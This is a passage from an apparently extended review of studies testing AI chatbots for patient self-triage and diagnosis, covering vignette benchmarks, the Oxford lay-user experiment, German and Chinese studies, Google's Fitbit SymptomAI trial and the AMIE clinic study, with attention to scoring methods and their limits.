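Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much these instructions mattered. They first wrote their own version of the asthma case and gave it to five models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Two other models changed almost as much, while two of Anthropic's Claude models were right every time in both formats. From this first study, an early version of the paper concluded that natural conversation corrects the triage failures.

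The group then ran the 60 original vignettes, without the 16 variations, through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They varied the wording of the message and the form of the answer separately. For the natural wording, they had a model rewrite each vignette as a patient might put it, without adding or removing facts, and a doctor checked the results. The last column of the table covers the same four asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes that produced the 52 percent.

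| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Acceptable advice, all cases | Under-triage, emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with all the original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Natural | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Natural | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Free answers made the emergency results worse this time, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew their general claim. Much of the increase in under-triage came from converting the prose answers into letters. For the diabetic patient without blood tests, the models typically said that this looked like ketoacidosis and told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. Two LLMs then scored the main recommendation without its conditions, so these answers were often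 classed as "within 24–48 hours" and therefore as under-triage.

A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers considered such advice safe. But users who can't measure ketones have to work out for themselves that the last condition applies to them and that they should therefore go now.

The doctor also disagreed with the original team about the asthma patient with symptoms only, whom the models under-triaged in every format. The original team's three doctors had agreed very closely, but all three were authors of the study, and one had collected the guidelines they used. The reviewing doctor's choice fell within the original team's range in only six of the 15 disputed answers. This is a small sample of difficult cases, but it suggests that some of the apparent errors are disagreements between doctors.

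The reply makes the 52 percent a less reliable estimate, but it does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test the product because it was not available in Australia. The fair comparison is on the basic versions of the four emergency vignettes, where ChatGPT Health's error rate was 25 percent and their models' was 16.7 percent, though this comparison rests on very few answers. According to the original team's log, ChatGPT Health ran on a small model, GPT-5 mini, and a stronger one might do better. But it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours for a patient whose test results indicated an emergency.

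The instructions given to a model can distort a test. Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, found that GPT-4o mini, an older small model, under-triaged practically every urgent case in a set of Japanese vignettes. For example, it usually chose self-care for a swollen face with throat discomfort. But the model's instructions were to behave as a lay person, not a clinician, so the result may reflect the role it was playing more than the advice it would give a patient.

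### Chatbots and NHS 111 online

People in England who are unsure where to go can use NHS 111 online, the health service's symptom checker, which works from fixed rules. Brown (2025), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, compared it with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten written cases, five of them emergencies. Each got nine right. NHS 111 referred a patient with acute glaucoma, which can destroy sight, for a phone call from a nurse instead of to the emergency department. Both chatbots sent a patient with an uncomplicated kidney infection to the emergency department when a family doctor could have treated it.

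The three systems' results were too close for ten cases to show which system is best, and one doctor wrote the cases, decided the correct answers and ran each case once. The systems differed more clearly in method. NHS 111 recognized three emergencies on its opening page and asked 8 to 22 questions about each of the other cases. The two chatbots asked a total of one question in the whole test. They are therefore quicker to use, but they depended on the first message containing everything important, as Brown's messages did.

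Brown also scored vague answers generously. When a chatbot suggested several courses of action, she counted the most urgent one. Gemini was scored as correct on an ectopic pregnancy, which can kill within hours, even though it offered less urgent options alongside the emergency department. This rule would also have marked as correct the conditional advice about ketones that the other study often counted as under-triage. Readers cannot compare two studies' error rates without checking how each scored mixed answers.

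### Whether chatbots ask before they advise

In *CARE-BENCH*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) counted asking for more information as a possible right answer. They reconstructed 500 cases from sources such as online medical consultations and revealed each one to the chatbot in up to three stages. At every stage the chatbot could ask for information, suggest self-care, recommend an ordinary appointment or recommend urgent care. If a user says only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?", the chatbot should ask for more information and briefly warn about danger signs. If the user then mentions weakness on one side, the chatbot should recommend urgent care.

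The researchers tested 11 models on 269 held-out stages. When the right response was to ask, the models did so only 19 percent of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action raised this to 33.5 percent. When they didn't ask, they most often recommended an ordinary appointment. They were much better at recognizing urgent cases, doing so 73 percent of the time without the instruction and 76 percent with it.

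Hua and colleagues also found that the models made different kinds of errors. With the short instruction, GPT-5.5 missed 10 percent of urgent cases but recommended professional care in 57 percent of the stages where the patient did not yet need it. Gemini Pro did so in 15 percent of those stages but failed to recommend care in 64 percent of the stages where the patient needed it. A health service worried about crowded emergency departments might reasonably prefer Gemini Pro, while a parent worried about a sick child might prefer GPT-5.5.

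The rate of asking is low partly because many answers mixed advice, warnings and questions, and the test counted only the main action. ChatGPT's answer to the dizziness message included useful questions, but they came after two paragraphs about lying down and calling an ambulance, so a dizzy person might not reach them.

The test has other weaknesses. GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and classified all the answers. The human checkers were a public health student and a medical trainee. A length limit may have cut off or otherwise affected about 9 percent of the answers. These problems make small differences between models unreliable, but they are unlikely to explain why all 11 models had trouble.

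### Severe harm in doctors' questions to specialists

The tests above score only the decision about where to go and how soon. Medical advice usually contains several recommendations, and leaving one out can be as dangerous as including a bad one. MYCIN's cholera advice, for example, left out the treatment for diarrhea.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that counts such omissions. The test's 100 basic cases come from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists, so a doctor had already seen the patient and decided what to ask. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions from 1 (doing this could cause severe harm) to 9 (not doing this could cause severe harm). An error counts as severe only if all three agreed on the 1 or the 9.

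Depending on the model, the advice contained a potentially severe error in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases. Omissions made up more than 80 percent of these errors. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37 percent of cases, so every model was better than no advice. However, each patient in these cases had a doctor who was already consulting a specialist, so doing nothing was not the alternative to using a chatbot.

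The omissions figure is probably somewhat too high, because the LLM that graded the answers often marked a step as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. A doctor or experienced nurse would fill in many such steps automatically, but a lay user could not.

Wu and colleagues also gave the cases to 101 American generalist doctors, who worked on some with GPT-5.4 and on others without AI. The doctors wrote better plans with GPT-5.4 but still scored below the strongest models alone, partly because they left out good recommendations it had made. A doctor's check can therefore remove sound advice as well as errors. The scoring exaggerates this loss if busy doctors simply wrote shorter answers, and a written plan differs from what they would do for a patient.

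### The person missing from the vignette

In most of these tests, someone with medical knowledge wrote the description that a patient would otherwise have to give. The asthma vignette gives the number of hours and inhaler uses, and half of the ChatGPT Health vignettes include examination findings or test results. A real person with asthma might write "my chest is bad again" and mention the inhaler only if asked.

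Ramaswamy and colleagues believe that their tidy cases make the chatbot look better than it would in real use. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that a single-message test could also make it look worse, because patients cannot answer its questions as they could in real use. Both arguments are reasonable, so written cases alone cannot show whether real users would get better or worse advice than the tests suggest.

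*Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, November 2026) tested 16 models on real cases as well as invented ones. The models assign a probability to each level of urgency instead of writing an answer. The best got 72 percent of 233 invented cases right. In 10,000 real cases, the highest agreement any model reached with an existing triage program was only 56 percent. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the existing program may itself have been wrong, but the first is not a reliable guide to how such a model would perform in service.

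The models were more useful for identifying emergencies early, using little more than the main complaint and answers to questions about danger signs. If designers accepted a 5 percent error rate, the best model could determine for about half of users whether there was an emergency, and the rest would continue answering questions. Bontrup therefore recommends using such models to shorten a symptom checker's questionnaire but not to replace its triage.

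Vignette tests also don't measure what patients do with the advice. A real patient told to go to the emergency department might stay at home because there is nobody to watch the children, and a real asthma patient told to wait might call an ambulance as soon as breathing became harder. The program would still get full marks for the first answer and lose a mark for the second. One of the journal's reviewers objected that people in a true emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than to consult ChatGPT Health. Ramaswamy and colleagues answered that some will consult it anyway, since it is free and available at any hour. Their vignettes could not measure how many people would do so, or what they would do next.

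## Experiments in which lay people act out a case

Researchers can study what people do with a program's advice by asking healthy volunteers to act out a written case. The volunteer reads about a patient, imagines being that patient, chooses what to tell the program and decides whether to follow its advice.

### The Oxford experiment

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Oxford experiment in which 1,298 UK adults acted out cases between August and October 2024. Three doctors helped write ten scenarios, from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung, and revised them until they agreed on the best of five options: self-care, a routine appointment with a family doctor, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache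 at the cinema. He has a subarachnoid hemorrhage, or bleeding around the brain. Each scenario also describes the patient's daily life and medical history, including irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered.

The team randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3, and one used Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. These participants had to consult their chatbot at least once per scenario and could continue for as long as they liked. The fourth group, the control, could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of them used a search engine or went directly to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each participant did at most two scenarios, and each group supplied 600 answers.

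Participants said which service they needed and which medical conditions had influenced that choice. The first answer counted as correct only if it matched the three doctors' choice exactly. Four other doctors had listed the conditions they would consider in each scenario, and participants got credit for the second answer if they named any condition on the combined list, even if they misspelled it.

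About 43 percent of all participants' answers gave the right disposition, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing among five levels of urgency. None of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group, and all four groups tended toward under-triage. Lay people have scored higher elsewhere, for example 60.9 percent without any help in *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons*, but those participants had only three levels to choose from.

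Fewer than 34.5 percent of the chatbot users' answers included a relevant condition, while heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* gives a figure of 47 percent for the control group. But the chatbots themselves did very well when the team gave them the full scenarios and asked them the same two questions.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right disposition: model given the scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
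| Right disposition: people using the model | below 44.2% | below 44.2% | below 44.2% |
| Relevant condition: model given the scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Relevant condition: mentioned in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant condition: in the person's final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

Deciding where to go for care matters more than naming the condition. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* points out that someone with chest pain and breathlessness who goes to the emergency department will get help without knowing the cause. On their project's website, Bean and colleagues write that people "are better off using online searches or their own judgment." In this experiment, that was true of naming conditions, but chatbot users chose where to go about as well as everyone else. With 600 answers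 in each group, the study could also easily have missed a true benefit of about five percentage points.

### Where the right answer got lost

GPT-4o named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when it was given the whole scenario, but in only 66% of conversations with people. Fewer than 35% of the participants' final answers included one. The rate therefore fell by about 29 percentage points in conversation, and by at least 31 more between the conversation and the final answer. Perfect descriptions of the symptoms would not have prevented the second drop.

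To find out what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of chatbot and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out some of the necessary information. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. A doctor would have asked for these details, which were in the scenario, but the participant presumably did not know that they mattered.

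The way people phrased their questions also limited the answers. Several participants mostly asked questions such as "Could this be related to stress?" instead of asking for a list of possible causes. The researchers had explicitly asked the models to name the relevant conditions. Some of the drop from 95 to 66 may therefore be due to this difference in questions rather than to symptoms that participants left out.

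The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations, the chatbot's first answer was correct, but it added wrong suggestions after the participant gave more detail. In two others, the chatbot based its answer on one incidental term, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. In a single conversation, a chatbot gave a British participant part of an American phone number and advised calling the Australian emergency number.

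GPT-4o advised one person with the hemorrhage scenario to lie down in a dark room and another to seek emergency care, though both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Bean and colleagues treat this as an extreme example of inconsistency between very similar messages. But only the person sent to emergency care wrote that the headache had come on suddenly, which is the classic warning sign of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, so the difference in advice had some basis. The advice to lie down was still dangerous, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis. A single question about how the headache began would probably have revealed the sudden onset.

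*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* separates human factors in the Oxford results, such as incomplete descriptions, from model factors, such as inconsistent answers. The hemorrhage conversations are harder to sort this way, since few people would blame a patient if a doctor failed to ask how a headache began. Ranji, a hospital physician in San Francisco, also concludes that patients should not use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage for now. That may be prudent, but it goes further than the Oxford comparison, in which people with chatbots chose the right service about as often as people without them.

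The second loss occurred after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of these were on the doctors' list. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7 percent of those were on the list. If participants had been good at telling the right suggestions from the wrong ones, their percentage would have been much higher than the chatbots'. One of two participants who seemed to treat the chatbot like a person justified a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident."

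A few participants did better. One who was given the kidney stone scenario noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms, corrected it and reached the right conclusion. Another apparently held back some information and later used it to test the chatbot's suggestions, much as a skeptical doctor might.

### When people only have to use the advice

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a German experiment from March 2024 in which 600 people each received one of 27 cases. The cases came from real patients who had written down their symptoms while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care. They then saw a ready-made answer from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom checker that had done well in earlier tests, and chose again. The researchers had entered the symptoms beforehand, so participants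 did not have to describe them and could not leave any out.

Ada's advice raised the share of correct decisions from 53.2 to 64.5 percent, while ChatGPT's left it almost unchanged (54.8 percent before, 54.2 percent after). Nearly all the improvement with Ada came from cases in which self-care was enough. Participants recognized 13.1 percent of these before seeing Ada's advice and 36.9 percent afterwards. With ChatGPT, the share fell from 16.3 to 8.1 percent. Participants also recognized more of the emergencies after seeing either program's advice, but so few participants had an emergency case that this increase could be due to chance.

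This is good evidence that a program can improve lay people's decisions without a doctor, here mostly by sparing them an unnecessary appointment. But it is close to a best case, because trained people had filled in Ada's questionnaire, and Ada had solved 19 of the 27 cases (70 percent). A worried parent might give it worse information, which could shrink or eliminate the improvement. The ChatGPT result is harder to explain away, because people's decisions did not improve even when ChatGPT was given every symptom and its answer was on the screen.

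Most people kept their first decision (73 percent of those who saw Ada's answer and 83 percent of those who saw ChatGPT's). That limited both the benefit of good advice and the damage from bad advice. Of the 29 people who started out right and then got wrong advice from Ada, 21 kept the right answer, as did 22 of 36 with ChatGPT. The paper also reports how many people who started out wrong switched after correct advice, but those figures are inconsistent. It counts 170 such people for Ada, but only about 141 of the 301 participants in that group started out wrong.

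Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people who typed in the symptoms themselves while thinking aloud. People who recognized the symptoms from their own experience often decided at once and saw little reason to consult a program. Others found the information overwhelming. One participant had been fairly sure that the case was not urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst possible diagnoses first, and said afterwards, "I feel so confused now." Participants who could not reconcile the advice with what they already believed tended to decide that the case needed a doctor soon. A chatbot that lists many possible causes to be thorough can therefore lead to more doctor visits, even when each cause is medically reasonable.

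### How easily people change their minds

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* cites evidence that patients act on chatbots' medical advice regardless of its quality. The German participants were harder to sway, but they were deciding whether to see a doctor, a decision most adults have some experience with. They may be easier to sway about which disease is causing the symptoms.

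In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 volunteers each read eight short cases, picked one of three diagnoses for each and rated their confidence. A recorded voice, introduced as an AI, then recommended either the same diagnosis or a different one, and the participant chose again. The researchers had written a plausible explanation of two or three sentences for every option, so the recommendation depended only on whether they wanted it to agree or disagree with the participant.

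Participants changed their diagnosis 45.7 percent of the time when a spoken recommendation contradicted them and 1.2 percent when it agreed. Half of the recommendations came in a human-like voice with breaths and hesitations, and half in a flat, machine-like one. Participants clearly heard the difference, but it had no detectable effect on how often they changed their diagnosis. Making a chatbot sound more like a machine may therefore do little to make people skeptical of it.

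The study's title calls the effect confirmation bias, which means favoring information that supports what one already believes. The 1.2 percent seems to be weak evidence of this, since hardly anyone would drop a diagnosis that an adviser had just endorsed. The 45.7 percent is more interesting. Switching could be sensible for someone who had been guessing and thought the program knew more. However, participants switched after only a few sentences of explanation, and the experiment gave them no reason to think the program was reliable.

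A program may do more harm by agreeing with users than by contradicting them. Participants became more confident when the voice agreed with them, but their confidence barely changed when it contradicted them. Someone who mistakes a heart attack for indigestion might therefore wait longer to get help if a program agrees than if they had never asked. The experiment cannot show how often this happens, because none of the diagnoses counted as correct, no doctor had checked the cases, the volunteers had nothing at stake, and most of them came from the researchers' extended social circles.

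### Why exams and simulated patients gave no warning

Developers usually test a model's medical knowledge with exam questions, which are much cheaper than experiments with people. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions about the conditions on their doctors' lists from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams, and compared the models' scores with the results of the people who had used the models. The models mostly reached the human passing standard of 60 percent. In several combinations of model and scenario, the model scored above 80 percent on the exam questions, while its users scored below 20 percent.

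An exam question supplies the relevant findings and a short list of possible answers, so the model does not have to get details such as pain after meals from the user, and nobody has to understand its reply. Exam scores also did little to predict which scenarios people would find hard. This result is less reliable than it looks, because some scenarios had very few matching questions (tinnitus had only six), so chance had a large effect on their scores. But this hardly matters for the main point, since people almost always did much worse than the exam scores.

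Simulated patients predicted real people's results no better than testing the chatbots directly on the scenarios. The team had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations with the three chatbots, giving it the scenario and instructions to use everyday language, keep its messages short and assume no medical knowledge. These simulated patients chose the right disposition 57.3 percent of the time, close to the 56.3 percent that the chatbots averaged when they read the scenarios themselves. Real people who talked to the chatbots scored about 13 percentage points lower than the chatbots did alone.

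The simulated patients were also far too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten chose the right disposition or all ten chose a wrong one. Real people varied much more, and the simulations predicted real people's results only weakly for dispositions and not at all for conditions. An LLM told to act like someone without medical knowledge still has that knowledge, which probably influences the symptoms it mentions. It also reads all of a long reply, which a tired person may not do.

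The simulated patients named a relevant condition only 60.7 percent of the time, while the models averaged 94.9 percent when given the scenario directly. This suggests that the human participants were only part of the problem. Some information seems to be lost whenever a conversation replaces a complete case description and a direct question, whether the participant is human or simulated.

### Objections to the Oxford result

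The scenarios can be criticized as unrealistic. They stated all the relevant symptoms in plain language, and doctors had made sure that the right disposition would be obvious to a professional, which made the test easier than real life. But it was also harder in one way, because if a chatbot asked about something the scenario did not cover, the participant could only guess or say that they did not know, while a real patient could often have answered.

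The wording of a case can also change the kind of mistake people make. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* compared traditional cases with cases in patients' own words. Lay people's overall accuracy was nearly the same, 60.9 and 62.4 percent, but with the patients' words they recognized more emergencies and fewer self-care cases. This may partly explain why the Oxford participants tended to choose too little care while the Germans often sent people to a doctor unnecessarily. The Oxford finding of under-triage may not hold for cases written differently. The wording is less likely to explain why the chatbot groups did no better than the control group, since all four groups had the same scenarios.

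The control group had a search engine and, usually, a good free website from a national health service. This is a fair comparison for people in Britain who would otherwise look up their symptoms, but it is much less informative about people whose language has no such website. Levine and Mehrotra (2021), in *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, asked 5,000 American adults to judge cases before and after an internet search. Searching made their diagnoses slightly more accurate but did not change the accuracy of their triage. If the same was true in the Oxford experiment, the chatbots probably also added little to people's unaided judgment about where to go for care. This is an inference, because the Oxford experiment had no group without any help.

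The comparison has also become harder to repeat. In 2024, few search results came with an AI-written summary. A control group using a search engine today might read an LLM's answer before opening any website, so the experiment would partly compare one LLM with another.

The objection most likely to change the conclusion is that all three models date from 2024 and much stronger ones have replaced them. Even perfect use of GPT-4o would have produced the right disposition only 64.7 percent of the time, so a better model could help users more. But users may not get that benefit. GPT-4o alone was 16 percentage points better than Llama 3 at choosing a disposition, yet people using GPT-4o did hardly any better than people using Llama 3.

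Better conversation might help. A chatbot that asked the right questions could elicit the symptoms users left out, and one that ended with a single clear instruction would leave them less to sort out. This too is open to some doubt, because the models that Hua and colleagues tested, some of them much newer, seldom asked for more information when they should have. But they were tested on written cases, and a new experiment with people could still produce different results from Oxford's.

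Researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China have completed a larger experiment with somewhat newer models. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, 6,360 adults each judged one of 48 cases, then used either a DeepSeek model or a search engine and judged it again. The first judgment shows what people would do without help, which the Oxford design could not show. The registry entry gives no results, but it shows that the researchers excluded anyone who finished in under three minutes with the search engine or under six with DeepSeek. This could bias the comparison if it removed more hasty people from one group than from the other.

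The hardest objection to settle is that the participants were acting. Those in Oxford received £2.25 and risked nothing by choosing badly, so some may have put little effort into the conversation. A person in real pain has more reason to try, but may also be too frightened or too ill to type much. Both the chatbot users and the control group were acting, which partly protects the comparison between them, but a chatbot depends more than a search engine does on what the user can tell it. Someone with real gallstones can feel where it hurts, without having to remember it from a page, and can press on the spot if the chatbot asks.

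## Trials in which patients consult the machine about a real illness

Trials with patients who are really ill have no agreed right answer to compare the advice with, so researchers usually have to get one from a doctor who sees the patient. People who stay at home after using a program therefore tend to be missing from the results, which makes unchecked advice hard to study.

### Letting the program lead the interview

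*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that Google ran in the Fitbit app from June 2025 to April 2026. About 40,000 American users enrolled, and 13,917 of them completed at least one conversation with a chatbot about their symptoms. Each participant was randomly assigned one of five versions of the chatbot, which all ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash but had different instructions.

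One version let the user lead and responded much as an ordinary chatbot would, except that it had to keep to health topics. Two versions took a history the way medical students learn to, asking where the symptom is, when it began, how severe it is and what makes it better or worse. One of these used a fixed list of questions, while the other could rephrase them or skip any that did not apply. The other two versions chose their own questions, and one also gave the user an updated list of possible diagnoses after every reply.

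Of the participants, 1,228 reported a diagnosis from a doctor or other health professional, and three family physicians judged the chatbot's performance in 517 of these cases. They counted it as correct if the reported diagnosis was among its first five suggestions. The versions with standard medical questions were correct 77.5 percent of the time and those that chose their own questions 72.1 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. All four did significantly better than the user-led version. Breda and colleagues report an average gain of 27.57 percent but don't specify whether this means percentage points, which would put the user-led version at about 47 percent, or a relative increase, which would put it at about 59 percent.

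The likely reason is that users, like the participants in the Oxford experiment, leave out details they don't know are important. They also rarely mention symptoms they don't have, although the absence of fever can be as informative as its presence. A program that asks questions gets both kinds of information. Which questions it asks seems to matter less, since the chatbot did about as well with its own questions as with the medical school list.

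A better model cannot easily make up for information the user left out. When the researchers gave the same conversations to newer and larger Gemini models, the diagnoses improved only slightly. The newer models might have conducted better interviews, but the researchers could not test that on finished conversations.

Part of the gap between the versions may also be due to the number of diagnoses each one listed. The paper describes the user-led version as having an instruction to list possible diagnoses, but according to a footnote in an appendix, this version had no special instruction to produce such a list at the end. If the footnote is right, the user-led version may sometimes have offered fewer than five diagnoses and so had fewer chances to be correct.

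Patients also do not always answer the chatbot's questions. One participant typed only "Fatigue", and the chatbot replied with four sets of questions, including how long the fatigue had lasted and whether there were other symptoms, such as headaches. A nurse would probably have asked one question at a time. The participant answered "Headache", and the chatbot asked five more sets of questions, all about the headache. The participant then said the fatigue had lasted about a year. The participant's reported diagnosis was Hashimoto's disease, an autoimmune disease of the thyroid, but the physician who reviewed the conversation thought it contained too little information to support that diagnosis.

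A second Google trial found that structure helped in an easier task, preparing for a doctor's appointment. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of chatbot built on the same model. One followed a set sequence, asking about the visit and the patient's health, explaining what was likely to happen, answering questions and suggesting topics to raise with the doctor. The other had only minimal instructions. Both kept a written summary for the patient.

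Three primary care doctors reviewed 272 completed conversations without knowing the study's design. They judged the preparation comprehensive at every step in 67.2 percent of conversations with the structured chatbot and 50.6 percent with the other chatbot. Both kinds of conversation were usually safe (93.7 and 96.4 percent), and the difference could be due to chance. Patients also preferred the structured chatbot. Afterwards, 73.8 percent of those who used it felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0 percent of the others.

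However, the patients' ratings did not correlate significantly with the doctors' ratings of the same conversations, so a patient's feeling of being well prepared is poor evidence that the advice was good.

Tan and colleagues assigned 5,960 people to a chatbot, but only 802 had a conversation that counted in the analysis. Because so many dropped out, the groups were less similar than random assignment would have made them. For example, 35 percent of the conversations with the structured chatbot were about a visit to a specialist, compared with 23 percent of the others. Two weeks later, only 59 people reported that they had since seen a clinician. Of these, 72 percent in the structured group and 69 percent in the other group had raised the topics they had prepared, so the trial found no clear difference in what patients did at the appointment. It did not measure their health. All the participants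 had said they wanted to prepare for a visit, so the trial tested chatbots as an aid to seeing a doctor. People who consult a chatbot to avoid an appointment may ask it for different things.

### Doctors reading the chatbot's transcripts

Breda and colleagues also compared the Fitbit chatbot with doctors. For each of the 517 cases, two of the three physicians read the conversation with the chatbot's diagnoses removed, and each listed five possible diagnoses. The third physician then ranked their lists and the chatbot's without knowing who had written each one. The chatbot's list ranked first in more than half of the cases, compared with the third expected by chance.

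The chatbot also did better when the third physician checked the lists against the reported diagnosis. The paper gives an odds ratio of 2.56. Because the comparison was paired, this means that when only one of the two lists contained the diagnosis, that list was the chatbot's about two and a half times as often as the doctor's. The chatbot's advantage came from cases in which the doctors were not confident. In the other cases, it did about as well as they did.

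One possible explanation in the paper is that the model has learned from its training data which illnesses are most likely with a given set of symptoms, and relies on this when it has little other information. If so, it is using something close to the base rates that MYCIN largely left out. A program could score well on a typical group of patients by naming common illnesses and still miss the rare emergency, which is the case that most needs a doctor.

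The doctors also worked under harder conditions than in a normal consultation. They could not ask questions, examine the patient or look anything up, and had to work from an interview the chatbot had conducted. Breda and colleagues think this made little difference, since the chatbot also did better in conversations the physicians considered complete. That reasonably supports the model's ability to reason from text, but it does not show that the chatbot would do better than a doctor who could feel the patient's abdomen or read the medical record.

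The diagnoses used to judge the chatbot are also uncertain. They came from the participants, who may have misunderstood or misremembered what their doctors told them, and the doctors may have been wrong. Participants reported the diagnosis after seeing the chatbot's suggestions, which could have affected how they worded it. Some had received it before they opened the app. A person who has lived with an illness for years can describe it much better than someone who noticed the first symptom that morning, so the chatbot may do worse with new illnesses than these figures suggest.

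An LLM graded the chatbot's diagnoses for the whole group of 1,228, somewhat more leniently than the physicians did. It found the reported diagnosis among the chatbot's first five suggestions in 72.6 percent of cases and in first place in only 43 percent. The physicians also rated whether the chatbot's information was appropriate and how much harm it could do. The accuracy figures cover only the diagnoses, not whether the chatbot told people how soon to get help, which matters more to someone deciding whether to call an ambulance.

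Every participant whose diagnosis the researchers counted had seen a health professional, before the conversation or in the weeks after it. The other 12,689 participants came closer to receiving unchecked advice, since the chatbot had no connection to their doctors. The researchers told them in the consent form that the advice was not medical care, but some may have acted on it anyway. The researchers did not find out what these participants did next or whether they recovered.

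The researchers did have data from the participants' Fitbits. Among 1,546 people for whom the chatbot gave a respiratory infection as the most likely diagnosis, heart rate and sleep had changed in the days before the conversation. This is useful evidence, independent of what they reported, that many of them really were ill. But a faster pulse is not enough to distinguish a cold that will pass from pneumonia that needs treatment.

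### A clinic study with a physician watching every chat

Google has tested a more elaborate chatbot, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), in a clinic. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 adults at a primary care practice in Boston who talked to it between April and November 2025, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE took a history and summarized it for the patient to correct. It then presented possible diagnoses and, if the patient wanted them, next steps to discuss at the appointment.

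A physician watched every conversation on a shared screen and was to stop it if anyone was in immediate danger, the chatbot seriously upset the patient, its advice could cause clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. None of the 100 conversations had to stop for any of these reasons.

The physicians spoke up on three occasions. One asked about further symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's claim that the patient's past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) instead reports that physicians corrected or added to as many as six conversations.

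These counts understate how much checking took place. After every conversation, the physician talked to the patient, answered questions and was supposed to correct any errors. All 100 patients therefore had a doctor's check within minutes, before they had much chance to act on the advice. Two of the three remarks were about recognizing an emergency, where a lay user alone would have had the least protection. The two patients might not have come to harm without the physician, but the study was rightly designed not to test this.

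None of the 100 conversations was stopped, which is encouraging, but the true rate of dangerous conversations could still be fairly high. If 3 in every 100 conversations were dangerous enough to stop, a study of this size would still have no stops about one time in twenty. A 3% rate would be too high for a chatbot with a million users.

The patients were also safer to advise than the public. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. None of the patients went on to need emergency care, so the study could not show whether AMIE would recognize an emergency and send the patient to hospital. A public chatbot would also have had to deal with two more people, who had to leave the study when the conversation revealed that they wanted to talk about a pregnancy or a mental health problem,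 not the reason they had given the clinic.

Ninety-eight of the 100 patients saw a doctor or nurse practitioner at the clinic. Of the other two, one had recovered, and the other was outside Massachusetts and so could not have the video appointment under state law. Both later saw their own doctors and had come to no harm.

Eight weeks after the appointments, three physicians used the medical records to decide what illness each patient had had. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 90 percent of cases and put it first in 56 percent. Its lists contained up to seven suggestions, though, and in 52 of the 98 cases no test had confirmed the final diagnosis. The clinicians who made the diagnoses had also received AMIE's list before the visit. Some did not read it, but the others may have favored the diagnoses on it, which would make AMIE look more accurate.

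Brodeur and colleagues also had physicians compare AMIE's treatment plans with the clinicians' own, without telling them which was which. The physicians' safety ratings did not differ significantly, but they considered the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective. The patients and their clinicians never saw AMIE's plans, so this part of the study resembles the tests on written cases and does not show what would happen to a patient who followed such a plan at home.

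### When the patient takes the advice to the doctor

Chatbots can also change the care of people who go to a doctor anyway. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June and early July 2025. The hospital's patients are mostly rural. They book appointments directly with specialists, have no family doctor to advise them, and spend about nine minutes in the consulting room.

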